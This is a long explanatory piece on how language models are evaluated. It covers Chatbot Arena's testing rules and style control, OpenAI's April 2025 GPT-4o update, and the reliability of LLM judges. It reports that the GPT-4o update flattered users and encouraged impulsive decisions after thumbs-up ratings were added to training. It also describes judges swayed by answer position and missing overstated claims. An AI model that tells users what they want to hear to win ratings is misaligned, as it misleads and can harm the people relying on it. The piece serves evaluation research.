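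Arena also rejected the researchers' figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9%. Much of the difference comes from definitions. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights. Adding the researchers' 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%.

In response to the charge of favoritism, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Arena also denied having a secret policy, pointing to rules from March 2024 that described preview testing of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. A lab could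 have read the old rules without realising that its competitors were testing dozens of variants.

Arena's remaining objection was to the ArenaHard experiment, the source of the relative gain of up to 112% reported in the paper's abstract. Arena noted that the experiment used a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so it could not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Arena said the unequal sampling was deliberate, because showing the best models more often makes the site more pleasant to use.

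### Arena's rules in 2026

The critics had asked for five changes. Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Requested change | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant | Developers receive results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" |
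| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena dealt with part of the problem by adding labels. In May 2025, it introduced a warning label for scores from developers that had tested more than ten variants at once. Since September 2025, any model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" label until it has enough votes from after its release. The preliminary label works well against lucky scores, because the developer chose which variant to release before the new votes were cast. It does not remove the advantage a developer gains by finding or training a variant that voters really do prefer.

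The rules also cover the Maverick problem. To get a leaderboard score at an early release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. A lab can still train its public model to please voters, and Arena does not object. In June 2025, LMArena wrote that when its tests and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing!"

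### The GPT-4o update

Optimising for preferences went wrong at OpenAI that same spring. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

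ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For this update, OpenAI added those ratings to the reward signals it already used in training. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented figures shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs data gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This happens even though the main reward still has the larger weight, because the gap between the two answers is twice as wide in the thumbs data.

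The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not give the weights of the reward signals or results from a version trained without the thumbs data.

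Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who were given the new model, and seemed to like it, with those of other users. But this test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would naturally do well.

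The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model and said that this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good test scores and happy users and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems with deception, personality or other model behavior as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early,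 and announce even small changes.

OpenAI kept using user feedback, with good reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible but hard to measure. A user who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose money a year later, when nobody will connect the loss with the answer.

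### What voters notice, and what style control removes

Arena voters normally judge answers to their own questions, so they know better than anyone what the question meant and how much detail would help. They can easily tell when an answer misses the point, refuses a reasonable request or is tedious to read. They are much less able to catch a false statement about something they don't know, and often they asked because they didn't know. A voter who had asked about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases could easily have missed the error about interest rates, as GPT-4 did.

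When people can't check the substance, presentation may decide the vote. Arena tries to remove this effect with a statistical adjustment called style control, introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Ordinary ratings explain each vote by the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds the differences in style between their two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s)}}$$

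Here ξ is a model's strength, as before, and each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature. The original version used four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The program uses the votes to estimate the models' strengths and γ, how much each feature helps an answer win, at the same time. For length, *z* is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

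Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the coefficient is per standard deviation of length difference, as is usual for such measures, an answer longer by that amount than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of votes. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, more than most of the gains from private testing in the table above.

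After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts suggest that some small models had ranked high partly because their answers were long and heavily formatted.

Style control can remove too much, because longer answers are sometimes better. An answer that works through a maths problem step by step is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right. The method doesn't identify why long answers win more votes, so it may subtract some of the credit for good reasoning along with the credit for padding. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation and hoped to run randomized trials in which researchers could vary the length or formatting.

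The correction can also remove too little, because flattery and a confident tone are not among the four features. A model like the April GPT-4o would have kept any votes it gained from them. LMArena later worked on a similar control for sentiment, but developers can always find an appeal nobody has measured yet. The size of style's effects also differs between tasks. When Arena opened its search leaderboard in August 2025, it found that style affected those votes differently and left the correction out of the default ranking.

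### Checking facts separately

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that tests whether answers are true, which style control doesn't do. A program picks out the factual claims in a sample of answers, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a separate "factuality battle". By default, these battles make up 25% of the combined ranking and human votes make up 75%. An answer that makes no factual claims can't lose a factuality battle, but it will do badly with voters if it is unhelpful.

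Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. In ordinary text chats, 87% of claims were true, and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but voters will still see false claims regularly.

Models that won more votes were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", or almost unrelated. Most models at the top of the human ranking lose points as factuality gets more weight. OpenAI's models mostly rise, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or stay level. These results depend on the accuracy of the AI fact-checkers, which Arena calibrated on claims with verified labels, and they cover only claims that a web search can settle. Still, the weak link between votes and factuality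 is strong evidence that voters miss many errors or don't mind them much.

Visitors still have to switch on the factuality ranking. Meanwhile, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which uses reward models trained on millions of Arena votes to judge and rank other models. These reward models can score a new model before people have voted on it, but if voters tended to overlook false claims, training on their votes will have reproduced that flaw.

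## What does agreement with human labels prove about a judge?

A judge's test set records the opinions of whichever people the researchers recruited, on questions that may not have one right answer. So the 85% agreement with people that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 is not like an exam mark of 85 out of 100, which is based on an answer key.

### Chance and ties

Random choices between A and B agree with human labels half the time, and chance agreement can be even higher when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people consider 90 of 100 chatbot replies harmless. A judge that labels every reply harmless agrees with them 90% of the time, even if it doesn't read the replies.

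Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that calls everything harmless has an expected agreement of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

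The kappa for 85% agreement therefore depends on how often the graders use each label. If A and B are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If both graders label 90% of replies harmless, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.17.

Norman and colleagues calculated kappa for 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, in an audit of about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. The highest was for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with people in 84.9% of comparisons. The researchers call the difference between the agreement rate and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

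Chance explains less than half of the difference between the audit's 84.9% agreement and its kappa of 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, since MT-Bench's human labels are "A", "B" or "tie". The audit's agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas its kappa appears to include them.

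An invented set of 100 comparisons shows how much this can matter. The judge in this example never declares a tie.

| | People prefer A | People prefer B | People call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 34 | 6 | 10 |
| Judge prefers B | 6 | 34 | 10 |

Without the ties, the judge matches people in 68 of 80 comparisons, which is 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.70. With the ties, it matches them in 68 of 100. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.47. Correcting for chance accounts for 15 points of the 38-point drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.47, and including ties accounts for the other 23. The average drop in the audit was 38.6 points.

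Norman and colleagues explain the drop differently. They write that if chance agreement on three balanced labels is one third, agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but the formula gives 0.70 to 0.78. Their results on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two answers and no label is a tie, also suggest that ties are the main cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with those labels 95.6% of the time. With two balanced verdicts, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.91, and the measured value was 0.898.

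Ties are still a fair part of the test, because a judge that never declares one will pick a winner where people see no difference. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66%, and agreement between two people fell from 81% to 63%. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, those figures give a kappa of about 0.49 for GPT-4 and a person and about 0.45 for two people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.511 is well below the maximum of 1, but it looks normal compared with the agreement between two people.

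Two other studies measured both kappas directly. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, LLM judges and pairs of experts checked answers to 101 tasks against rubrics. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges with people on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations.

| Test | Judge | Kappa, judge and person | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench with ties (estimated above) | GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
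| *PRBench* | o4-mini | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *Judge's Verdict* | GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In all three tests, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The level of agreement varies because some tasks are much more clear-cut than others. A kappa of 0.60 is as good as an expert's on *PRBench* but would be poor on *Judge's Verdict*.

### The same judge on different benchmarks

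A judge's agreement with people on one benchmark is a weak guide to its performance on another. This table gives the kappa ranks of seven of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
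| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the ranking between benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges' kappas all lie within 0.135 of each other, so small differences decide the order. Llama's lead over Minimax is only 0.035, and the standard error of a kappa is roughly 0.016 with 2,391 comparisons.

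On JudgeBench, where one answer to each question is objectively correct and guessing would get half of them right, Minimax picked the right answer 87% of the time and Llama 66%. Noise cannot explain that gap. The two benchmarks test different abilities, and Llama predicts people's preferences about as well as the best judges do but is much worse than Minimax at picking the correct answer. A developer who knew only that Llama agreed with people 84% of the time would not have known about this weakness.

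Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.813 on *Judge's Verdict*, which made it one of only four judges that agreed with people noticeably better than people agreed with each other. But in the 21-judge audit it ranked 20th, 21st and 19th, with a kappa of 0.271 on JudgeBench.

The audit used a single prompt template and switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that normally think before they answer. With full reasoning, some judges would probably do better on the hard questions, and the ranks would change again.

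### Experts and crowdworkers

Agreement also depends on who supplied the labels. Most benchmarks merge their annotators' ratings into one gold label, so readers can't tell whether different groups would have validated the same judge. SummEval, the collection of summary ratings described earlier, keeps expert and crowdworker ratings separate. Sixteen systems each summarized 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries on four qualities.

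*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) had an LLM judge, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, score all 1,600 summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. The table gives correlations, which are close to 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If one grader is always stricter than another by the same amount, their exact agreement falls but their correlation does not.

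| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would conclude that the judge works reasonably well if they had only the expert ratings, and that it is worthless if they had only the crowd ratings. Using a more capable judge does not remove this discrepancy. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

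Noisy labels are the usual explanation for a low correlation, and they do not explain this one. If one rater's reliability is *R*₁, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence, a single crowdworker's ratings had a reliability of 0.493, so the average of five has a reliability of 2.465/2.972, or 0.83. The average of the three experts had a reliability of 0.79. To correct a correlation for noise in the labels, researchers divide it by the square root of the labels' reliability. This correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033.

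The crowdworkers were consistent, but their ratings depended more on the article being summarised than on the system that summarised it. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, against about 6% by chance. Perhaps the crowdworkers reacted to how clear or interesting the story was. SummEval is meant to compare summarisation systems, but the crowd's ratings hardly differ from one system to another.

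SummEval screened its crowdworkers, paid them an average of $12 an hour and gave them the same instructions as the experts, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that the crowdworkers were careless. The experts, however, rated everything twice and could see each other's scores the second time. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles rating scales and more than two raters), rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round. The data can't show how much of the gap between the groups comes from expertise and how much from the second round.

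Narayanan's result comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. Freitag and colleagues found a similar split in machine translation in 2021, where automatic metrics tracked professional translators' ratings better than crowd ratings. Nobody knows how common such splits are, because few datasets allow the check. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval had everything needed to run the check on individual items.

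### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes a judge and a person disagree and both have reasonable views. In their MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's reasoning whenever its choice differed from theirs. The annotators called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, so in at least 41% they found GPT-4's view reasonable but still preferred their own. Some annotators may have been deferring to a fluent explanation, but many of these comparisons probably had no single right answer, and an agreement score still counts such disagreements as errors by the judge.

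*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where the instructions allow more than one reasonable rating of the same item. Most validation studies use forced choice, where a rater must select exactly one option. Raters can instead give a response set, marking every option they consider reasonable.

The loss of information is easiest to see with a toxicity filter. Suppose people and two judges label 100 chatbot replies. Twenty are sarcastic jokes that a person could reasonably call toxic or not toxic. When people must choose one label, they pick "not toxic" for all twenty.

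| Replies | People, forced choice | People, response set | Strict judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 20 sarcastic | Not toxic | Either | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 20 abusive | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | 10 toxic, 10 not toxic |

The strict judge agrees with the forced choices 80% of the time and the lax judge 90%, so the usual validation would select the lax judge, even though it misses half of the abuse. The strict judge differed from the forced choices only on borderline cases, and no reasonable person would object to its decisions there.

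If the platform wants to block anything that could reasonably count as toxic, the strict judge is right on all 100 replies and the lax judge on 70. If it wants to block only clear abuse, the strict judge is right on 80 and the lax judge on 90. A developer who sees only the forced choices can't tell that the platform has to choose between these policies, because the forced choices record the sarcastic jokes and the harmless replies in the same way.

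Actual models settle borderline cases in very different ways. When LLM judges rated the fluency of SummEval's summaries in both formats, some would also have accepted the positive option in about 10% of the cases where they picked the negative one, and others in 53%. Two judges with the same view of which ratings are reasonable can therefore get quite different agreement scores.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They used various measures of agreement to select the best judge, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In one fluency test, the usual method picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by an extra 28 percentage points.

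The 31% is the top of the range, and on some tasks both methods chose the same judge. The figure also rests partly on simulation, because the existing datasets had only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume which other options those people would have accepted, and they tried a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The loss grew as they assumed more indeterminacy. When they assumed only a little, the loss was slight if they compared the judge with the whole spread of human ratings instead of the majority label.

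### Ratings without a stable preference

A person can also give a rating without having a preference to report. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the human feedback used to train today's models has the same defect. They call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and which can therefore change with the wording.

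Two datasets were searched for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54. The greeting gives a rater almost nothing to judge. The answer about Kanye West can reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which of these occurs to the rater first.

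In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are, and some pairs of prompts have the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, the maximum harm, and a reworded version at 0.

Not all human feedback is this unstable. In about 80% of the near-identical PRISM pairs, the same person's two scores were less than 15 points apart. The researchers agree that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They also used their own judgment to sort 44 unstable ratings of identical material into types, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. This count covers only cases they had selected for being inconsistent. Inattention could explain some of these cases, but the researchers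 reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content.

Inconsistent raters can push the gold labels in one direction as well as add noise to them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the labels depend on who counts as a reliable rater, but not that the new labels are better. The link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be partly an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

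Some disagreement with the labels is harmless. No judge can reliably predict whether a person will give "Hi there!" a 10 or a 100, and failing to do so doesn't make it worse at its job. But if a quirk of wording moved the labels in a consistent direction, a judge could match them by learning the quirk, and that agreement would be worthless as evidence that it judges well.

### What high agreement does establish

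High agreement supports the modest claim made earlier for HealthBench and GDPval, that a judge can stand in for one more rater as long as the raters, the question and the material stay much the same. The test in *PRBench* is a sensible one to copy. *PRBench* compared three candidate judges with two experts on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did about equally well and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat worse, so *PRBench* used o4-mini because it was cheaper.

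A judge can be more accurate than a single rater. Under the assumptions used earlier for GDPval's grader (one right answer, no ties and independent mistakes), 81% agreement between two people means that each is right about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people then means that it is right about 94% of the time. This is plausible, since people get tired and misread things. But the calculation fails if the judge and the people make the same mistakes, for instance because both favor longer answers.

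Agreement is also highest where the difference in quality is large. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and on nearly 100% when one model was much stronger. Such a judge can safely be used to reject a clearly inferior model. Its verdicts on closely matched models are less informative, but collecting more of them can help. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and a judge matches each person's choice 70% of the time, whichever model the person chose. The judge will prefer A in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of comparisons. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 2, so detecting it takes about six times as many comparisons, which is affordable at a fraction of a cent per verdict. But if the judge's mistakes favor B, more comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain.

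LLM judges can rank prompts in the same order as humans on average, even when the two agree only weakly on individual verdicts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges graded the analyses. The judges were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the students. Yet both groups' average scores for the thoroughness of the legal reasoning put the prompts in the same order. The students' averages were 4.45, 4.22 and 3.95 out of 5, and the judges' were 4.13, 4.00 and 3.61.

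With three prompts and 22 cases, the matching order could be luck. If it is not, these judges could help a developer choose between prompts, but a lawyer would still need a person to check whether a particular analysis was sound.

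## Do judges respond to quality or to surface features and familiar style?

A judge can agree with people because it responds to the quality of answers, or because it responds to features that often accompany quality, such as length, tidy formatting or a familiar style. Agreement scores alone can't show which, so researchers try to find out by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

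### Order and length

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so it shouldn't change the verdict. When Norman and colleagues showed judges the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.8%. On JudgeBench, where the questions are harder, the median rate of changed verdicts rose from about 9% to 17%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Opus's fell to 2.2%. Weaker judges seem to choose by position when they can't tell which answer is right.

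Some of these changes are random and cancel out. Position bias is the part that favors one position, which the audit defines as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen but had a bias of only 0.020, so its changes didn't favor either position much. For a judge that never declares a tie, the bias can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change, which would be 0.095 for Qwen. The published figure is twice that, perhaps because of how the audit counted ties, so the scores are safer to use as a ranking than as literal percentages.

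The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose position bias was 0.125, were also the two most repeatable on MT-Bench. Their test-retest reliability was 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A developer who tested only for repeatability would therefore have picked them. Showing each pair of answers in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie cancels the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

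Length used to be a bigger concern. According to the audit, studies from around 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to style and length. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. A correlation of that size explains about 0.01% of the variation.

That is good news, but it comes from one benchmark and one prompt. The measure also compares answers that differ in many ways, rather than the same answer with and without padding. If the longer answers in the set were slightly worse, that could hide a judge's bias toward length.

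### Does the verdict change when quality changes?

A judge that scored every answer 7 out of 10 would pass all of these tests and still be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates, invariance (*S*) and sensitivity (*R*):

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit leaves quality unchanged})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the edit changes quality})$$

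A valid judge needs both a high *S* and a high *R*. The judge that always answers 7 has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. The two rates come from separate sets of edits, so even plentiful evidence that judges ignore irrelevant changes can't show that they notice relevant ones.

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." Changing "this river basin" to "all river basins" would overstate the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "improves" would overstate its strength. Rewording the original more formally would not overstate the claim.

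One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and models from other families acted as judges. Three human annotators decided which edits really made a sentence claim too much. Leaving this decision to people made sense because, in an earlier version, the checking model could veto edits and rejected all 12 that strengthened a claim. Each time, its output noted the change but dismissed it as unimportant.

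After the human review, 246 harmful edits (overstatements) and 96 neutral ones remained. The researchers had each judge give graded scores and chose a cutoff at which it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the neutral edits. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the neutral edits and caught 31.9% of the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most harmful edits, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout caught the fewest, at 9%.

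| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general rule | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
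| Remove a hedge ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal style | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

Harmful edits changed the judges' verdicts about six times as often as neutral ones, so the changes were clearly not just noise. The judges were worst at noticing when a hedge had been removed, perhaps because the sentence still reads well and nothing in it shows that anything is missing.

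These results cover one narrow aspect of quality and come mostly from small or cheap judges, so the strongest models may do much better. The sensitivity figure also depends on the cutoff, and a looser one would catch more overstatements but also raise more false alarms. The invariance figure doesn't cover padding. Chen and colleagues planned two neutral edits that lengthened the sentence, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they changed the claim.

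### Test sets that a judge can partly pass on surface features

A judge with low sensitivity can still agree well with gold labels if surface features predict those labels. Chen and colleagues tested how well such features predict the labels by training simple classifiers to guess which of two answers the gold label marks as better. The classifiers used only surface features such as length, punctuation and digit counts, hedging words and short sequences of letters.

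| Test set | Source of the labels | Surface classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Each answer's role in the pair | 54.7% |
| Scientific-claims set | Each answer's role in the pair | 99.6% |

The first four sets are public benchmarks and give the paper's headline range of 55% to 67%. A fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure. The last row is a more severe case, from a dataset by an overlapping group of researchers. Its labels record how a program generated each text, and that process left such clear traces that a judge could get nearly every label right without comparing any claim with its evidence.

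The public benchmarks are much better than that. The best judges agree with MT-Bench's human labels about 85% of the time and with RewardBench's 96% of the time, so they must be using more than the surface features these classifiers could exploit. But random guessing, at 50%, is too low a baseline. On MT-Bench, a classifier that uses only surface features reaches 67%, and two people agree on 81% of comparisons. The gap between judging without understanding the answers and judging as well as a person is therefore about 14 points, rather than the 31 points measured from random guessing.

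Labels that can be predicted from an answer's length or letter sequences may still be right, since longer answers are sometimes better and letter sequences carry some of the content. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether MT-Bench's voters rewarded style or preferred better answers that happened to look different.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove such clues. Chen and colleagues describe it as designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that favoring longer answers wouldn't help. But in the released data, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so length is still a usable clue, now in the opposite direction. RM-Bench does better because it includes each answer at three levels of style and compares the answers in each pair across all the combinations.

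These findings are compatible with the low length bias in the 21-judge audit. The audit tested whether the judges' verdicts follow length, while Chen and colleagues tested whether the labels follow surface features. A judge can ignore length on a test that a length-counting program would partly pass, but the test score doesn't show whether the judge relied on length. Length is also only one of the available clues, and the audit didn't measure the effect of formatting or stock phrases.

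### Judges that depart from their own rubric

A rubric is supposed to tie the judge to the qualities that matter. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked whether it does on the ArenaHard prompts. Four LLM judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict *o* follows from the five criterion scores *f*, a regression should be able to reconstruct it:

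$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The error term ε contains whatever the scores don't explain. A more flexible version of the regression, with squared terms and interactions, helped little. Each judge's own criterion scores left some of the variation in its verdicts unexplained: 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning on and up to 90% with it off. Much of what decided these verdicts was either noise or something outside the rubric, and the regression can't separate the two.

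Scores on the different criteria were also closely correlated, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs, although a rubric lists conciseness and completeness separately because they often conflict. Some correlation is natural, since strong models tend to be good at everything, but values this high suggest that the judges based all five scores on one general impression.

These judges are old and mostly small models. Many newer set-ups avoid the first problem by having a program calculate the total from the criterion scores, as in the weighted sum described earlier, so the model never gives an overall verdict. This doesn't solve the second problem, because the weights hardly matter if one impression determines the score on every criterion.

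### Self-preference

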